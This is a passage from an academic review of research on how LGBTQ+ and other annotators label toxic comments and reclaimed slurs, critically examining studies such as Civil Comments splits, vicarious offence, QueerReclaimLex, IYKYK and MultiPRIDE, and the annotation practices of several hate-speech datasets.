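Chance will produce some of these splits, as it will some of the wide gaps in average ratings. If half of each group would call a comment toxic, the probability that all five LGBTQ annotators call it toxic and all five control annotators do not is 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand such comments would produce several of these splits.

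Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, searched comments for gender and sexuality terms that annotators may not have recognised. They used a knowledge graph, a database of linked concepts, with more than 14,000 entries on these topics, including slang. The comments came from the part of Civil Comments in which annotators had also marked which groups each comment mentions. The researchers found related terms in 575 (3%) of the 18,948 comments that fewer than half of the annotators had marked as being about gender or sexual orientation.

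One example comment describes gender dysphoria as a mental illness. Gender dysphoria is distress that many transgender people experience, but none of the ten annotators connected the comment with LGBTQ+ people.

Unfamiliar terms probably explain only some of the 575 cases. One comment used "LGBTQ" in a long complaint about progressives, so the annotators either overlooked the term or thought it too minor to mark. Another was about abortion and "gender selection". The search also treated the last word of "Most liberals are white hon" as a transphobic slur, although the writer more likely meant "honey". Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not report the annotators' sexual orientation, so their results cannot show whether LGBTQ+ annotators would have recognised more of the terms.

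People who are not LGBTQ+ do recognise some indirect hostility. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents to label comments on American cable news videos. One commenter asked whether anyone would really want advice from Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender Olympic champion. The comment did not mention that Jenner is transgender, but majorities in all three groups found it offensive. They may have known that she is transgender and understood the implication, or objected only to the rude tone.

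All of this evidence is observational. Researchers could run a direct test by explaining the reference in each comment to a randomly chosen half of the annotators. If the explanation led non-LGBTQ+ annotators to label the comments much as LGBTQ+ annotators do, missed references would be a cause of the gap.

### Reacting to surface words

Some comments divided the groups in the opposite direction. One commenter quoted Jesus's instruction to "Love your neighbor as yourself" and added an exception for gay neighbours, whom "you shall reject as intrinsically disordered". Four of the five control annotators rated this toxic, and none of the LGBTQ annotators did.

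The writer was mocking Christians who reject gay people. The Catholic catechism calls homosexual acts "intrinsically disordered", and readers who recognise the phrase will spot the irony more easily. Taken literally, the sentence is an order to reject gay people. The groups disagreed in the same way about a comment that objected to the "bigotry" of blaming a man's alleged behaviour on his being gay.

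African American annotators differed from the control group on similar comments about race. One sarcastic comment said a man was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control annotators rated it toxic, but none of the African American annotators did. In each case the writer was criticising prejudice, but used words that also appear in prejudiced comments.

The control annotators may instead have understood both comments correctly and answered the question reasonably. An annotator could understand the irony about loving one's neighbour and still find it disrespectful to Christians. Religious people gave more severe ratings in Kumar and colleagues' survey, and the control group may have been more religious than the LGBTQ group. Goyal and colleagues defined toxicity in terms of making people leave a discussion, and an accusation of bigotry can do that.

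Weerasooriya and colleagues provide some evidence on how single words affect ratings. Among their general political comments that contained one common swear word, Republicans found 94% offensive and Democrats 88%. Swearing often accompanies an insult, so these figures do not show how much the word itself mattered. Another comment equated diversity with "White shaming" but contained no swearing, and Democrats found it offensive while Republicans did not.

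None of these comparisons can show that surface words caused the ratings. Researchers could test this by rewriting the ironic comments as plain criticism and randomly assigning annotators to one version or the other. If the control group misread the irony, the plain version should lower its ratings much more than the LGBTQ group's.

### The connotations of "homosexual"

Two annotators can understand a comment the same way and still react differently to a term in it. In the United States, "homosexuality" was a psychiatric diagnosis until 1973, and the American Psychological Association now advises against using "homosexual" to describe people. Other words, including some reclaimed slurs, have become more acceptable among LGBTQ+ people.

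Matsick and Kruk's *Extending the Social Category Label Effect to Stigmatized Groups* reports three experiments with a total of 831 participants, most of them in the United States. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 206 people, nearly all gay or lesbian, to complete questionnaires about their identity and well-being that used either "homosexual" or "lesbian/gay".

Matsick and Kruk expected "homosexual" to make people report worse feelings about themselves. Instead, 11 of 14 measures showed no significant difference, and the other three differed in the opposite direction. For example, people who read "homosexual" reported slightly more comfort with their identity. Matsick and Kruk interpret these three results cautiously and conclude that the word probably had no systematic effect on questionnaire answers.

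The second experiment showed 332 people two versions of a form that asked about sexual orientation, one with "Homosexual" as an answer and one with "Lesbian/Gay". Each person then rated one version, chosen at random. Lesbian and gay participants rated the "Homosexual" version 3.19 out of 5 for inclusiveness and the "Lesbian/Gay" version 3.75. They also expected a school, workplace or doctor's office that used "Homosexual" to be less welcoming. The wording made no significant difference to heterosexual participants' ratings, and a direct comparison confirmed that the two groups reacted differently.

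In the third experiment, 293 people read text messages in which someone turned down lunch with a colleague to attend a diversity workshop. The sender explained that many of their coworkers were "lesbian and gay" in one version and "homosexuals" in the other. Participants rated the sender who wrote "homosexuals" as less accepting (3.07 against 3.73 on a six-point scale) and less tolerant. This time, heterosexual participants showed no sign of reacting less strongly than lesbian and gay participants.

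| Where the word appeared | Lesbian and gay participants | Heterosexual participants |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological questionnaires | No consistent effect | Not included |
| A question on a form | More negative reaction | No significant effect |
| A message from a coworker | More negative reaction | More negative reaction |

Matsick and Kruk suggest that heterosexual people notice the word "homosexual" more easily in a conversation than on a form. The messages also differed in grammar, since "homosexuals" is a noun and "lesbian and gay" is an adjective. Calling people "homosexuals" reduces them to a category in a way that "homosexual" on a form may not, which could explain why heterosexual participants objected to the message but not the form.

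Because assignment was random, the experiments show that wording can cause a negative reaction. The second experiment shows that this reaction can depend on the reader's identity, but the third shows that the difference between the groups can disappear in another setting. But participants rated forms and people; they did not label comments as hostile.

The word "homosexual" may have contributed to some of the splits in Goyal and colleagues' data. The comments about "deviations" and the gay priest both used "homosexual" or "homosexuality", and only LGBTQ annotators labeled them toxic. However, both comments also made an unfriendly claim, which could have caused the split on its own. Researchers could separate the two effects by replacing "homosexual" with "gay" in otherwise identical comments and showing each annotator one version at random.

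### Reporting a reaction or guessing someone else's

Weerasooriya and colleagues asked annotators how offensive they found each comment and how offensive supporters of other parties would find it. The researchers call the second judgement vicarious offence. Of the 2,310 comments, 1,110 were on general subjects, 600 mentioned abortion and 600 mentioned guns. About 750 annotators took part through Mechanical Turk, and each comment went to 20 of them, including at least six from each party.

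For each comment, the researchers took the majority answer within each party and calculated Cohen's kappa between the parties' answers. If people can predict another group's reaction, their guesses should match that group's answers better than their own reactions do. The table gives the published kappas for this comparison.

| Annotators and target party | General: own reaction | General: guess | Abortion: own reaction | Abortion: guess |
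|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans about Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Independents about Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Democrats about Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents about Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Democrats about Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Republicans about Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

On general comments, guessing how another party would react improved agreement with that party by at most 0.04 and sometimes reduced it. On comments about abortion, every group's own reactions matched the target party's answers better than its guesses did. Independents, for example, would have predicted Republicans' answers better by reporting their own reactions.

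Outsiders can also agree with one another about what a group finds offensive and still be wrong. On abortion, Republicans and Independents reached a kappa of 0.57 when they guessed what Democrats would find offensive, but neither group's guesses matched the Democrats' own answers. Straight annotators could likewise wrongly agree about what gay people would find hostile, so a high kappa among them would not show that they can stand in for gay annotators.

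The abortion results need some caution. Democrats and Independents agreed more than any other pair of parties on general comments (kappa 0.43) but hardly at all on abortion (0.03), which is surprising for two groups that usually have similar views. Careless labelling or a very uneven split between "offensive" and "not offensive" may have lowered the kappas.

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same comments in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*. Republicans agreed with one another more when they guessed how another party would react than when they gave their own reactions. A shared stereotype of Democrats could explain this, because it would lead Republicans to make similar guesses. Democrats showed the pattern clearly only when they guessed Independents' reactions.

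The same people answered both questions about the same comments, so differences between their own reactions and their guesses cannot come from who was asked. The design is weaker than a randomised experiment, though, because someone who has just reported a reaction may base the guess on it. It also compares political parties, not LGBTQ+ and non-LGBTQ+ people. Straight annotators with gay friends or relatives may guess LGBTQ+ people's reactions more accurately than Republicans guess Democrats'. The accuracy of such guesses matters for *ModelCitizens*, where non-LGBTQ+ annotators had to judge how toxic a post would be to LGBTQ+ people.

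### Bringing personal experience to mind

An annotator with relevant experience may not think of it while labelling a long list of comments. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried a method they call reflexive annotating, in which people consider how their background shapes each judgement. Thirty crowd workers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. They then highlighted passages, marked which parts of their identity had influenced them, and explained how.

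Reflection changed some people's minds. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair" but later noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. Others described kinds of discrimination they knew little about. But participants spent an average of 32 minutes on two short texts, and some found it upsetting to recall childhood experiences or uncomfortable to share personal information. The explanations were also not always reliable. One participant wrote that the beauty advertisement could exclude people on low incomes, but marked only her gender as relevant.

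Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not measure how much reflection changes ratings on average. *Activating the Annotator* added a comparison group. Its experiment used 30 posts without slurs or threats, ten each on immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality. Each of the 104 participants in the United States and Canada labelled the ten posts on one topic. Half had relevant experience, such as having migrated.

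Sixty participants read a short description of a public dispute related to their topic, then discussed it with a language model that asked one question at a time, usually over five turns. The model had instructions to explore seven areas of life, including class, ethnicity, language, and gender and sexuality, without naming them. Software turned the answers into a first-person account of about 174 words, which participants could reread while labelling.

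The other 44 participants labelled the same posts without the story, the conversation or the account, and their introduction to the study did not mention lived experience. Everyone rated how harmful each post was from 1 to 5, rated how relevant it felt to their own identity, and explained their answer in at least 50 words.

| Measure | Without the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
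| Average harm rating | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Average relevance to own identity | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Posts rated "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Entropy of the labels, in bits | 1.88 | 2.05 |

The increases in harm (*p* = .029) and relevance (*p* = .041) were statistically significant, and 25 of the 30 posts had a higher harm rating after the conversation. Agreement was already close to chance and fell further overall, although it rose slightly for the immigration posts. Entropy, which measures the variety of labels a post receives, rose for 20 of the 30 posts (*p* = .011). It is 0 bits if everyone chooses the same label and 2.32 bits if all five are equally common.

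Relevant experience made much less difference than having the conversation. Based on the published averages, participants recruited for relevant experience gave a mean harm rating of about 3.04, compared with 2.91 for the others, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = .61). Those with relevant experience found the posts more relevant to their identity (3.38 against 2.97). The researchers conclude that experience affects labels mainly when something brings it to mind. But with only 52 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect of experience on harm ratings.

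The researchers also analysed 240 of the written explanations from 24 participants. After the conversation, 51% of explanations drew on the annotator's own experience, group membership or familiarity with similar arguments, compared with 21% without the conversation. The share that relied on a post's literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. This suggests that people rely less on literal wording when they have their own experience in mind.

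The account on the screen may have made personal experience easier to cite, and participants were instructed to say whether their identity had affected their reading. Even so, 44% of the explanations participants gave after the conversation had no detectable connection to the account. Some participants used their background to justify a lower harm rating.

### Results for gender and sexuality

Only 24 people labelled the posts on gender and sexuality, 12 after the conversation and 12 without it. For the six of the ten posts that concerned gender alone, the average harm rating barely changed (from 2.94 to 2.88), but the entropy of the labels rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. The researchers suggest that the conversation made some people more severe and others more lenient. With so few people in each group, two or three unusual participants could have produced the same result.

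These figures are also weak evidence about comments on LGBTQ+ people. Most of the ten posts are about women, feminism or masculinity. The two closest to LGBTQ+ subjects are one in which the writer insists there are only two genders and one about fairness in women's sport, which many readers will connect with transgender athletes. The participants without relevant experience were all heterosexual men, and the published counts imply that the others all reported a different orientation. Because the others could include women, a difference between the groups could come from gender as well as sexuality.

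### Did participants guess what the researchers wanted?

The conversation may have changed the labels by revealing the study's purpose. Someone who has just answered personal questions about belonging and discrimination might assume the researchers expect the posts to seem harmful, and give higher ratings to be helpful.

The researchers acknowledge that participants may have followed a hint about the right answer, but argue that they should then have agreed more, not less. Carelessness could also have made the labels more varied, but both groups wrote explanations of about the same length, and participants who had the conversation did not spend significantly less time on each post.

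The argument works only if most participants would have responded to the hint in the same way. Suppose ten people would all have rated a post 2, but the conversation leads five to choose 3 to please the researchers while the other five ignore the hint. The average rises from 2 to 2.5, and entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit. A hint that only some people follow can therefore produce both main results.

A hint that posts are harmful explains the results for posts about gender less well, because their average rating did not rise. But participants might have inferred that the researchers wanted their identity to influence their answers, which could push people's ratings in different directions.

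The stories about public disputes may have had an effect of their own. Participants who labelled the religion posts read beforehand about a bakery that received hostile reviews for celebrating a minority holiday. Average harm ratings for posts purely about religion then rose from 2.53 to 3.33, the largest increase for any subject. The story could have made religious hostility more vivid even to people with no personal experience of it.

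The paper does not mention random assignment, so the two groups may also have differed from the start. A stronger experiment would randomly assign participants to conversations of the same length, about either their experience of the topic or something unrelated. Everyone would also read the same story, to separate its effect from that of the conversation. If harm ratings and the variety of labels rose only after the conversation about relevant experience, the change could not be explained by talking to a chatbot in general. Participants might still guess the study's purpose and label accordingly, so the researchers would also need to tell some of them to expect lower harm ratings and check whether their labels changed to match.

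## Do LGBTQ+ annotators agree with one another about reclaimed slurs?

LGBTQ+ annotators often disagree about slurs, even when the slur targets a group they all belong to. Members of that group may have reclaimed the word, using it without insult as a friendly form of address, for example, or as a name for themselves. Annotators therefore have to decide whether a post is hostile, affectionate or something in between. Their answers differ because they have different histories with the word and because a short post seldom shows who wrote it, for whom and why.

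### Pride and insular reclamation

Robin Jeshion's *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), a work in the philosophy of language, distinguishes two main kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, speakers use the word to express pride in belonging to the group and present it as an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie, but it remains an unacceptable name for the group. Jusińska (2021) gives "queer" as the standard example of pride reclamation and the n-word as the standard example of insular reclamation.

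The author's identity matters more for insularly reclaimed slurs than for words like "queer", which a straight journalist can now write in a headline without insulting most readers. An insularly reclaimed slur is still an insult when an outsider uses it, so an annotator needs to know who wrote the comment.

Marra's doctoral thesis, *Perspectives and Praxes for Socially Situated NLP*, describes a focus group with four LGBTQ+ participants in Italy. One said that "queer" was presentable in public, but that *frocio*, a slur for gay men, and its feminine form *frocia* were for use within the community or among close friends.

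### What a short post leaves out

An annotator normally has only the text, while friends who hear a slur in conversation usually know the speaker's orientation, hear the tone and see how other people react. Sometimes the text is enough, as in an Italian post that Marra discusses, whose writer is on the way home from Pride and a "*serata frocia*", roughly a queer night out. The mention of Pride makes a friendly reading likely. Without it, the same two words could come from someone sneering at the customers of a gay bar.

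Pronouns can also help, since a writer who uses a slur and then refers to the same people as "us" probably belongs to the group. But many posts contain no such clue, so researchers have asked annotators to judge the same post twice, once assuming the author belongs to the group and once assuming the author does not.

### One post, two possible authors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) used this method to build a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They selected tweets that a toxicity classifier had rated highly toxic but that seemed to use a slur without derogatory intent. They then replaced the slur in each selected tweet with a blank to make 109 templates.

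They then filled each blank with each of eight words in turn. Five refer to gender, including "sissy" and "transvestite", and the others are "queer", "dyke" and a slur for gay men. A tweet in which someone wished for another queer coworker became eight tweets. This keeps the rest of the sentence constant, but it can produce sentences that nobody would write, because people do not use these words interchangeably.

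Six transgender or non-binary people labelled the posts, with two labelling each post. The researchers recruited them through Queer in AI, a network for LGBTQ+ people in AI research. The annotators scored each post as harmful (1), not harmful (0) or uncertain (0.5), first as if its author belonged to the in-group and then as if its author belonged to the out-group. The in-group was the group that the slur refers to, such as lesbians for "dyke".

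Annotators found 15.5% of posts harmful if the author was in the in-group and 82.4% if the author was in the out-group. Part of this gap came from the definition of harm. Nine of the eleven kinds of harmful post it listed, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, counted only if the author was an outsider. The other two, making someone reasonably fear injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, applied to everyone.

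However, under the definition, an outsider's post counted as harmful only if it used a slur pejoratively or was harmful in some other way. The researchers had also chosen the original tweets because they did not seem derogatory. Annotators were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted a slur, discussed it, or objected to someone else's use of it.

The two annotators gave the same score to 83% of posts with an in-group author and 69.5% of posts with an out-group author. Dorn and colleagues report kappas of 0.80 and 0.60, respectively, which are too high for these percentages if they are ordinary kappas. A kappa of 0.80 with 83% agreement would imply chance agreement of 15%, but chance agreement is at least 33% when two people use three scores at the same rates as each other.

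The researchers may have counted "uncertain" as partial agreement with the other two scores. They also removed 88 posts that one annotator had scored 0 and the other 1. If they removed these posts before calculating the kappas, that would raise the kappas further. The kappas are therefore not comparable with figures from other studies.

### A hundred posts with one slur

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied real posts containing slurs and did not select them for being friendly. They collected about 12,000 posts from Twitter (now X), added examples from existing datasets, and selected 100 for each of three slurs: one for gay men, one for Black people and one for women. Each set of 100 included posts that a classifier had scored as highly toxic and posts it had scored as not toxic. Everyone who labelled a post belonged to a community that had reclaimed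 the slur in it.

The annotators judged whether each use was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether it would be pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither if the author were in-group. They also said whether they would want a moderation program to report the post as hate speech if the author were in-group, and if the author were out-group. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha and the most common answers for the anti-gay slur, excluding blanks.

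| Question about the anti-gay slur | Alpha | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | Yes 57%, no 43% |
| Report it if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | Yes 56%, no 44% |
| Report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | Yes 29%, no 71% |
| Whom does the slur target? | 0.16 | People from a community associated with the slur, 44% |
| What is the main context? | 0.13 | Discussion of identity 27%, sexualisation 25% |
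| What type of reclamation is it? | 0.07 | Neither 51%, insular 41%, pride 9% |

Agreement was lowest on the type of reclamation. When the researchers merged pride and insular reclamation into a single "reclaimed" label, alpha rose only to 0.096, so the distinction between the two was not the main difficulty. With the merged label, annotators agreed unanimously on only 11–13% of posts, depending on the slur. Six people choosing at random between two equally common answers would all agree on about 3%.

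Annotators wanted to report 56% of posts when the author was an outsider, but only 29% of the same posts when the author was an in-group member. This gap is smaller than the one in QueerReclaimLex, but it is better evidence that the author's identity matters to annotators, because they were not given a definition of hate speech that required them to treat the two authors differently.

Alpha was lower for in-group authors than for out-group authors because it corrects for chance agreement. With the answers in the table, two annotators would agree by chance on about 59% of posts by in-group authors and 51% of posts by out-group authors. The alphas then imply that pairs actually agreed on about 66% and 63%. This slight difference is in the same direction as the clearer one found by Dorn and colleagues, whose annotators also agreed more often when they imagined an in-group author.

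More than half the labels were "derogatory", yet annotators would have reported fewer than a third of the posts from in-group authors. This is partly because the instructions allowed "derogatory" to include mock rudeness. The researchers give the example of a post that used the slur to curse everyone who had bought concert tickets within a fraction of a second. A gay fan who writes this is being rude about other gay fans, but few readers would call it hate speech.

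### How far the numbers can be trusted

The paper gives the number of people who labelled the anti-gay slur as six in one passage and in the table of label counts, but as nine in another passage. Six is more likely, since the table contains exactly 600 answers to each question about the 100 posts. Six annotators form 15 pairs, and each person belongs to five of them, so one careless or unusual annotator affects a third of the comparisons.

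Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. The annotators probably know more about content moderation than most social media users, and the researchers do not claim that the annotators represent their communities. Some spoke English as a second language, which may have made slang and irony harder for them to interpret.

The instructions also left plenty of room for disagreement. The researchers gave annotators definitions but no training, and asked them to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community. Röttger and colleagues showed that instructions that encourage personal judgement can greatly reduce agreement on the same posts.

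Some disagreement had nothing to do with reclamation. Several posts used the anti-gay slur in its British and Australian sense of "cigarette", so it makes little sense to ask which type of reclamation they contain. The researchers describe the disagreement as meaningful signal rather than noise. To support this fully, they would have needed to ask people to label some posts twice and check how consistent their answers were.

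### Personal histories with a word

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators, three of whom had labelled the anti-gay slur. All three knew similar slurs in their native languages. One found the English word more "chic" than its equivalents at home, where slurs also reflect differences of class and caste. This annotator thought that the harm came from the speaker's intent and that "any word really" could be harmful.

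A transgender interviewee did not reclaim the slur because it seemed to them to belong to gay men who are not transgender. Someone with this view may have no friendly associations with the word, even though a researcher would count them as an in-group annotator.

Differences in cultural knowledge can also divide annotators. Two people gave opposite labels to a post whose author used the slur for women and wanted "a lemonade moment". One connected it with the singer Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and the other found it nonsensical.

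These accounts make it plausible that personal history affects how annotators label comments. However, the researchers did not measure whether annotators with similar histories agreed more, and three interviews are too few for that comparison.

### Who may use a reclaimed slur?

A larger survey also found no consensus about the rules for using such words. *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?* (Marra, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 279 people about who could legitimately use anti-LGBTQ+ slurs in a reclaimed way. Respondents could choose several answers, such as LGBTQ+ people, activists, friends, relatives, and writers or entertainers. The table converts the published counts into shares of each group.

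| Who may use reclaimed slurs? | LGBTQ+ respondents (132) | Other respondents (136) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7% | 13% |
| Only LGBTQ+ people | 12% | 9% |
| Anyone | 7% | 18% |
| Several of the listed groups | 74% | 60% |

Most LGBTQ+ respondents accepted reclaimed slurs from LGBTQ+ people and others close to them, but some thought nobody should use them and others thought everybody should. An LGBTQ+ annotator who thinks nobody should use these words may want to report a post that another considers harmless, even if both recognise that its author is gay and means no insult.

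The groups differed much more in experience than in opinion. Among LGBTQ+ respondents, 78% had used slurs or similar expressions in a reclaimed way, compared with about 32% of other respondents. Age may explain some of this difference, since the LGBTQ+ respondents were younger, and older respondents reported less contact with reclaimed language. The researchers distributed the questionnaire partly through their own networks, so the percentages may not hold for Italians in general.

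### Reclaimed slurs in three languages

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams built programs to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. The organisers collected 4,983 social media texts in Italian, Spanish and English, and 165 native speakers labelled them. Five people read each text and decided whether its LGBTQ+ terms were "used in a reclaimed way". The dataset keeps the majority's answer.

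| Language | Texts | Annotators | Majority label "reclaimed" | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 30 | 19% | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 65 | 15% | 0.30 |
| English | 1,711 | 70 | 9% | 0.16 |

Agreement was low in both English and Spanish. Missing context could explain the result in English, the only language for which the organisers had no author biographies, but biographies were available in Spanish. Biographies also often contain little information about identity. One team in the competition noted that many contained only phrases such as "Music lover" or the name of a city.

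The choice of words probably made the Italian texts easier to label. In the test data, 451 of the 456 Italian texts containing "trans" had the majority label "not reclaimed". Annotators can easily agree that an ordinary use of "trans" is not a reclaimed slur. But the Spanish texts also included many ordinary uses of "trans" and "queer", so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Majority labels can be questionable when agreement is as low as it was in English. One tweet labeled "reclaimed" came from someone who used a slur for transgender people only as an abbreviation for a car's transmission. The writer added that transgender people were too fabulous to abbreviate. The tweet is friendly, but the writer is hardly reclaiming the slur, because they explicitly refuse to use it for people.

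The organisers tried to include both LGBTQ+ and non-LGBTQ+ annotators, and recorded their gender and sexual orientation. They have not published separate alphas for LGBTQ+ annotators, so the table does not show whether LGBTQ+ annotators agreed with one another more than with everyone else. The organisers could calculate this from the labels they already have.

### Gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender and non-binary annotators

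Most anti-LGBTQ+ slurs target only part of the LGBTQ+ population, so an LGBTQ+ annotator may not belong to the group that a particular slur targets. Four of the six people who labelled QueerReclaimLex answered an optional question about which of its slurs they identified with. All four identified with "queer", but only two identified with "dyke", two with the slur for gay men and one with a slur for transgender people.

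This also makes the instruction to imagine an in-group author less clear. One annotator may picture a gay man as the author of a post with the anti-gay slur, and another may picture any LGBTQ+ person. If they disagree about whether to report the post, they may have had different authors in mind.

There is little evidence about how LGBTQ+ subgroups differ on reclaimed slurs. Giorgi and colleagues found subgroup differences on hate speech in general, and their findings for transgender people were based on only a few dozen annotators.

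The Italian survey included 33 gay respondents, 22 lesbians and 77 people with other orientations, most of them bisexual, but Marra and colleagues do not compare the three groups' answers. Neither study with only in-group annotators reports separate results for subgroups, and six people per slur would be too few for such results to mean much.

Researchers would need roughly 63 people in each subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between, say, gay and transgender annotators in the percentage of posts they would report. This estimate assumes that people within each subgroup differ widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With three people in each subgroup, the gap would have to be more than 45 points for the same chance of detection.

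### Shared knowledge without a shared verdict

Chance and colleagues conclude that in-group annotators alone cannot supply reliable labels for reclaimed slurs. Their results support this if the goal is a single correct label per post, since two members of the same community would often label a post differently. A company that hired one gay annotator would get labels that another might well reject.

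Neither this study nor the one by Dorn and colleagues included people from outside the community, so they can't show whether LGBTQ+ annotators are better than others at judging these posts. Outsiders might have agreed with one another even less, or they might have agreed more because they treated every slur as an insult. A program trained on such labels would flag friendly posts as abuse.

There is some indirect evidence that LGBTQ+ annotators have relevant knowledge. The Italian survey suggests they have far more practice with reclaimed words, and in Goyal and colleagues' experiment only annotators outside the LGBTQ group rated an ironic defence of gay people as toxic. Other examples are weaker. Chance and colleagues write that the "cigarette" meaning of the anti-gay slur is common knowledge in the queer community, but most British people know it whatever their orientation.

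Two annotators who understand a post equally well can also disagree about what should happen to it, because they weigh the possible harms differently. One interviewee who had labelled the anti-gay slur pointed out that removing a post may protect readers hurt by the word, but may also harm people who use it among themselves.

Researchers could separate the two by asking the people who wrote real posts what they meant, then having LGBTQ+ and other annotators guess the intent and say whether they would report each post. If LGBTQ+ annotators guessed more accurately, that would be direct evidence that they know something other annotators don't, even if they still disagreed about which posts to report.

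## Who should label comments about LGBTQ+ people, and what should be recorded?

The right annotators depend on what the labels are for. A company that enforces a written policy needs people who apply it consistently, whatever their identity. A researcher who wants to know how LGBTQ+ people read a comment has to ask many of them, since they often disagree with each other. Builders of LGBTQ+ datasets have chosen annotators in very different ways, but few have published each annotator's labels, which would show how much the choice mattered.

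### Four ways of choosing annotators

Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments*, collected 15,141 comments in English, Tamil and a mixture of the two. They found annotators through LGBT+ societies in Ireland and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. All of the annotators identified as LGBT+ or as allies. The annotators discussed disagreements in online meetings, and the researchers discarded any comment on which they could not agree.

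*HODI at EVALITA 2023* (Nozza, Cignarella and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on detecting hatred of LGBTQ+ people in Italian tweets. Three annotators from the Italian LGBTQIA+ community, two men and a woman, each labelled all 6,000 tweets and highlighted the words that made a tweet hateful.

For *HOMO-MEX*, Vásquez, Andersen and colleagues (2023) recruited six LGBT+ annotators and six who were heterosexual and not transgender. Two people from each group labelled each of 11,000 Mexican tweets. New annotators relabelled tied tweets, and a specialist decided any that were still tied.

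*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) presents a slang dataset of 3,405 sentences from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit. One of the researchers labelled most of them alone, deciding whether a term had its queer meaning, whether the sentence was harmful and whether its author belonged to the in-group. Thirty-three volunteers of various genders and sexualities then checked about 12% of the dataset.

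| Dataset | Annotators | Identity recorded? | Labels per text | Agreement | Individual labels released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakravarthi and colleagues | 10 | Only as "LGBT+ or ally" | At least 3 | Alpha 0.67 (English), 0.76 (Tamil), 0.54 (mixed) | None described |
| Nozza and colleagues | 3 | Yes, all LGBTQIA+ | 3 | Kappa 0.58 | No, majority vote only |
| Vásquez and colleagues | 12 | Yes, half LGBT+ | 4 | Kappa 0.43 | None described |
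| Veloso and colleagues | Mainly 1, with 33 volunteers | Yes, for the volunteers | Mostly 1 | AC₁ 0.66 for harm | None described |

AC₁, like kappa, corrects agreement for chance, but it falls less when one label is very common. AC₁ between the volunteers and the main annotator was only 0.22 on whether a sentence's author belonged to the in-group.

The volunteers' check gives limited support for calling *SLAyiNG* "community-validated". Volunteers checked only 12% of the dataset, and only one or two of them saw each sentence. The sample included a large share of the most sensitive sentences, so agreement on the rest may well be higher.

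The Mexican data include a measure of agreement among LGBTQ+ annotators, which is missing for the American cable news comments. Kappa was 0.449 among LGBT+ annotators, 0.371 among heterosexual ones and 0.430 among all four people who labelled a tweet. Four of the six possible pairs among those four people are mixed. If kappas could be averaged exactly, the mixed pairs would need a kappa of about 0.44, almost the same as for two LGBT+ annotators. This gives no sign that the two groups read the tweets differently. But most annotators had discussed examples together and all had taken a tutorial, which would have reduced any difference.

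Another group of four annotators then sorted the hostile tweets by target. On hostility towards gay men, agreement (kappa) was −0.055 among LGBT+ annotators and 0.732 among heterosexual ones. Vásquez and colleagues suggest that LGBT+ subcommunities may interpret language differently. However, kappa was also negative among women (−0.087) and high among men (0.789). If the LGBT+ and heterosexual pairs each consisted of a man and a woman, a single LGBT+ woman with unusual labels would produce this pattern. Checking this requires the individual labels, but the project's public repository, *HOMO MEX*, lists only the annotation guide and tweet IDs.

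### Guidelines for one reading or for many

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, every annotator applies the same stated interpretation, which suits building a classifier to enforce a platform's content policy. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, which suits research into how people differ.

The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 tweets. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20 among annotators who said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines, and 0.15 among those given only a short definition of hate speech.

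A short definition therefore did not increase agreement among annotators. Many datasets give them little more than that, and Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting labels neither follow one rule consistently nor represent a known range of opinion.

High agreement also doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. Twenty people can consistently apply guidelines that leave out indirect attacks on gay people. When guidelines are prescriptive, LGBTQ+ people may therefore have more influence by helping to write them than by applying them. Nozza and colleagues discussed their definition of hate speech and their guidelines with members of the community before labelling began.

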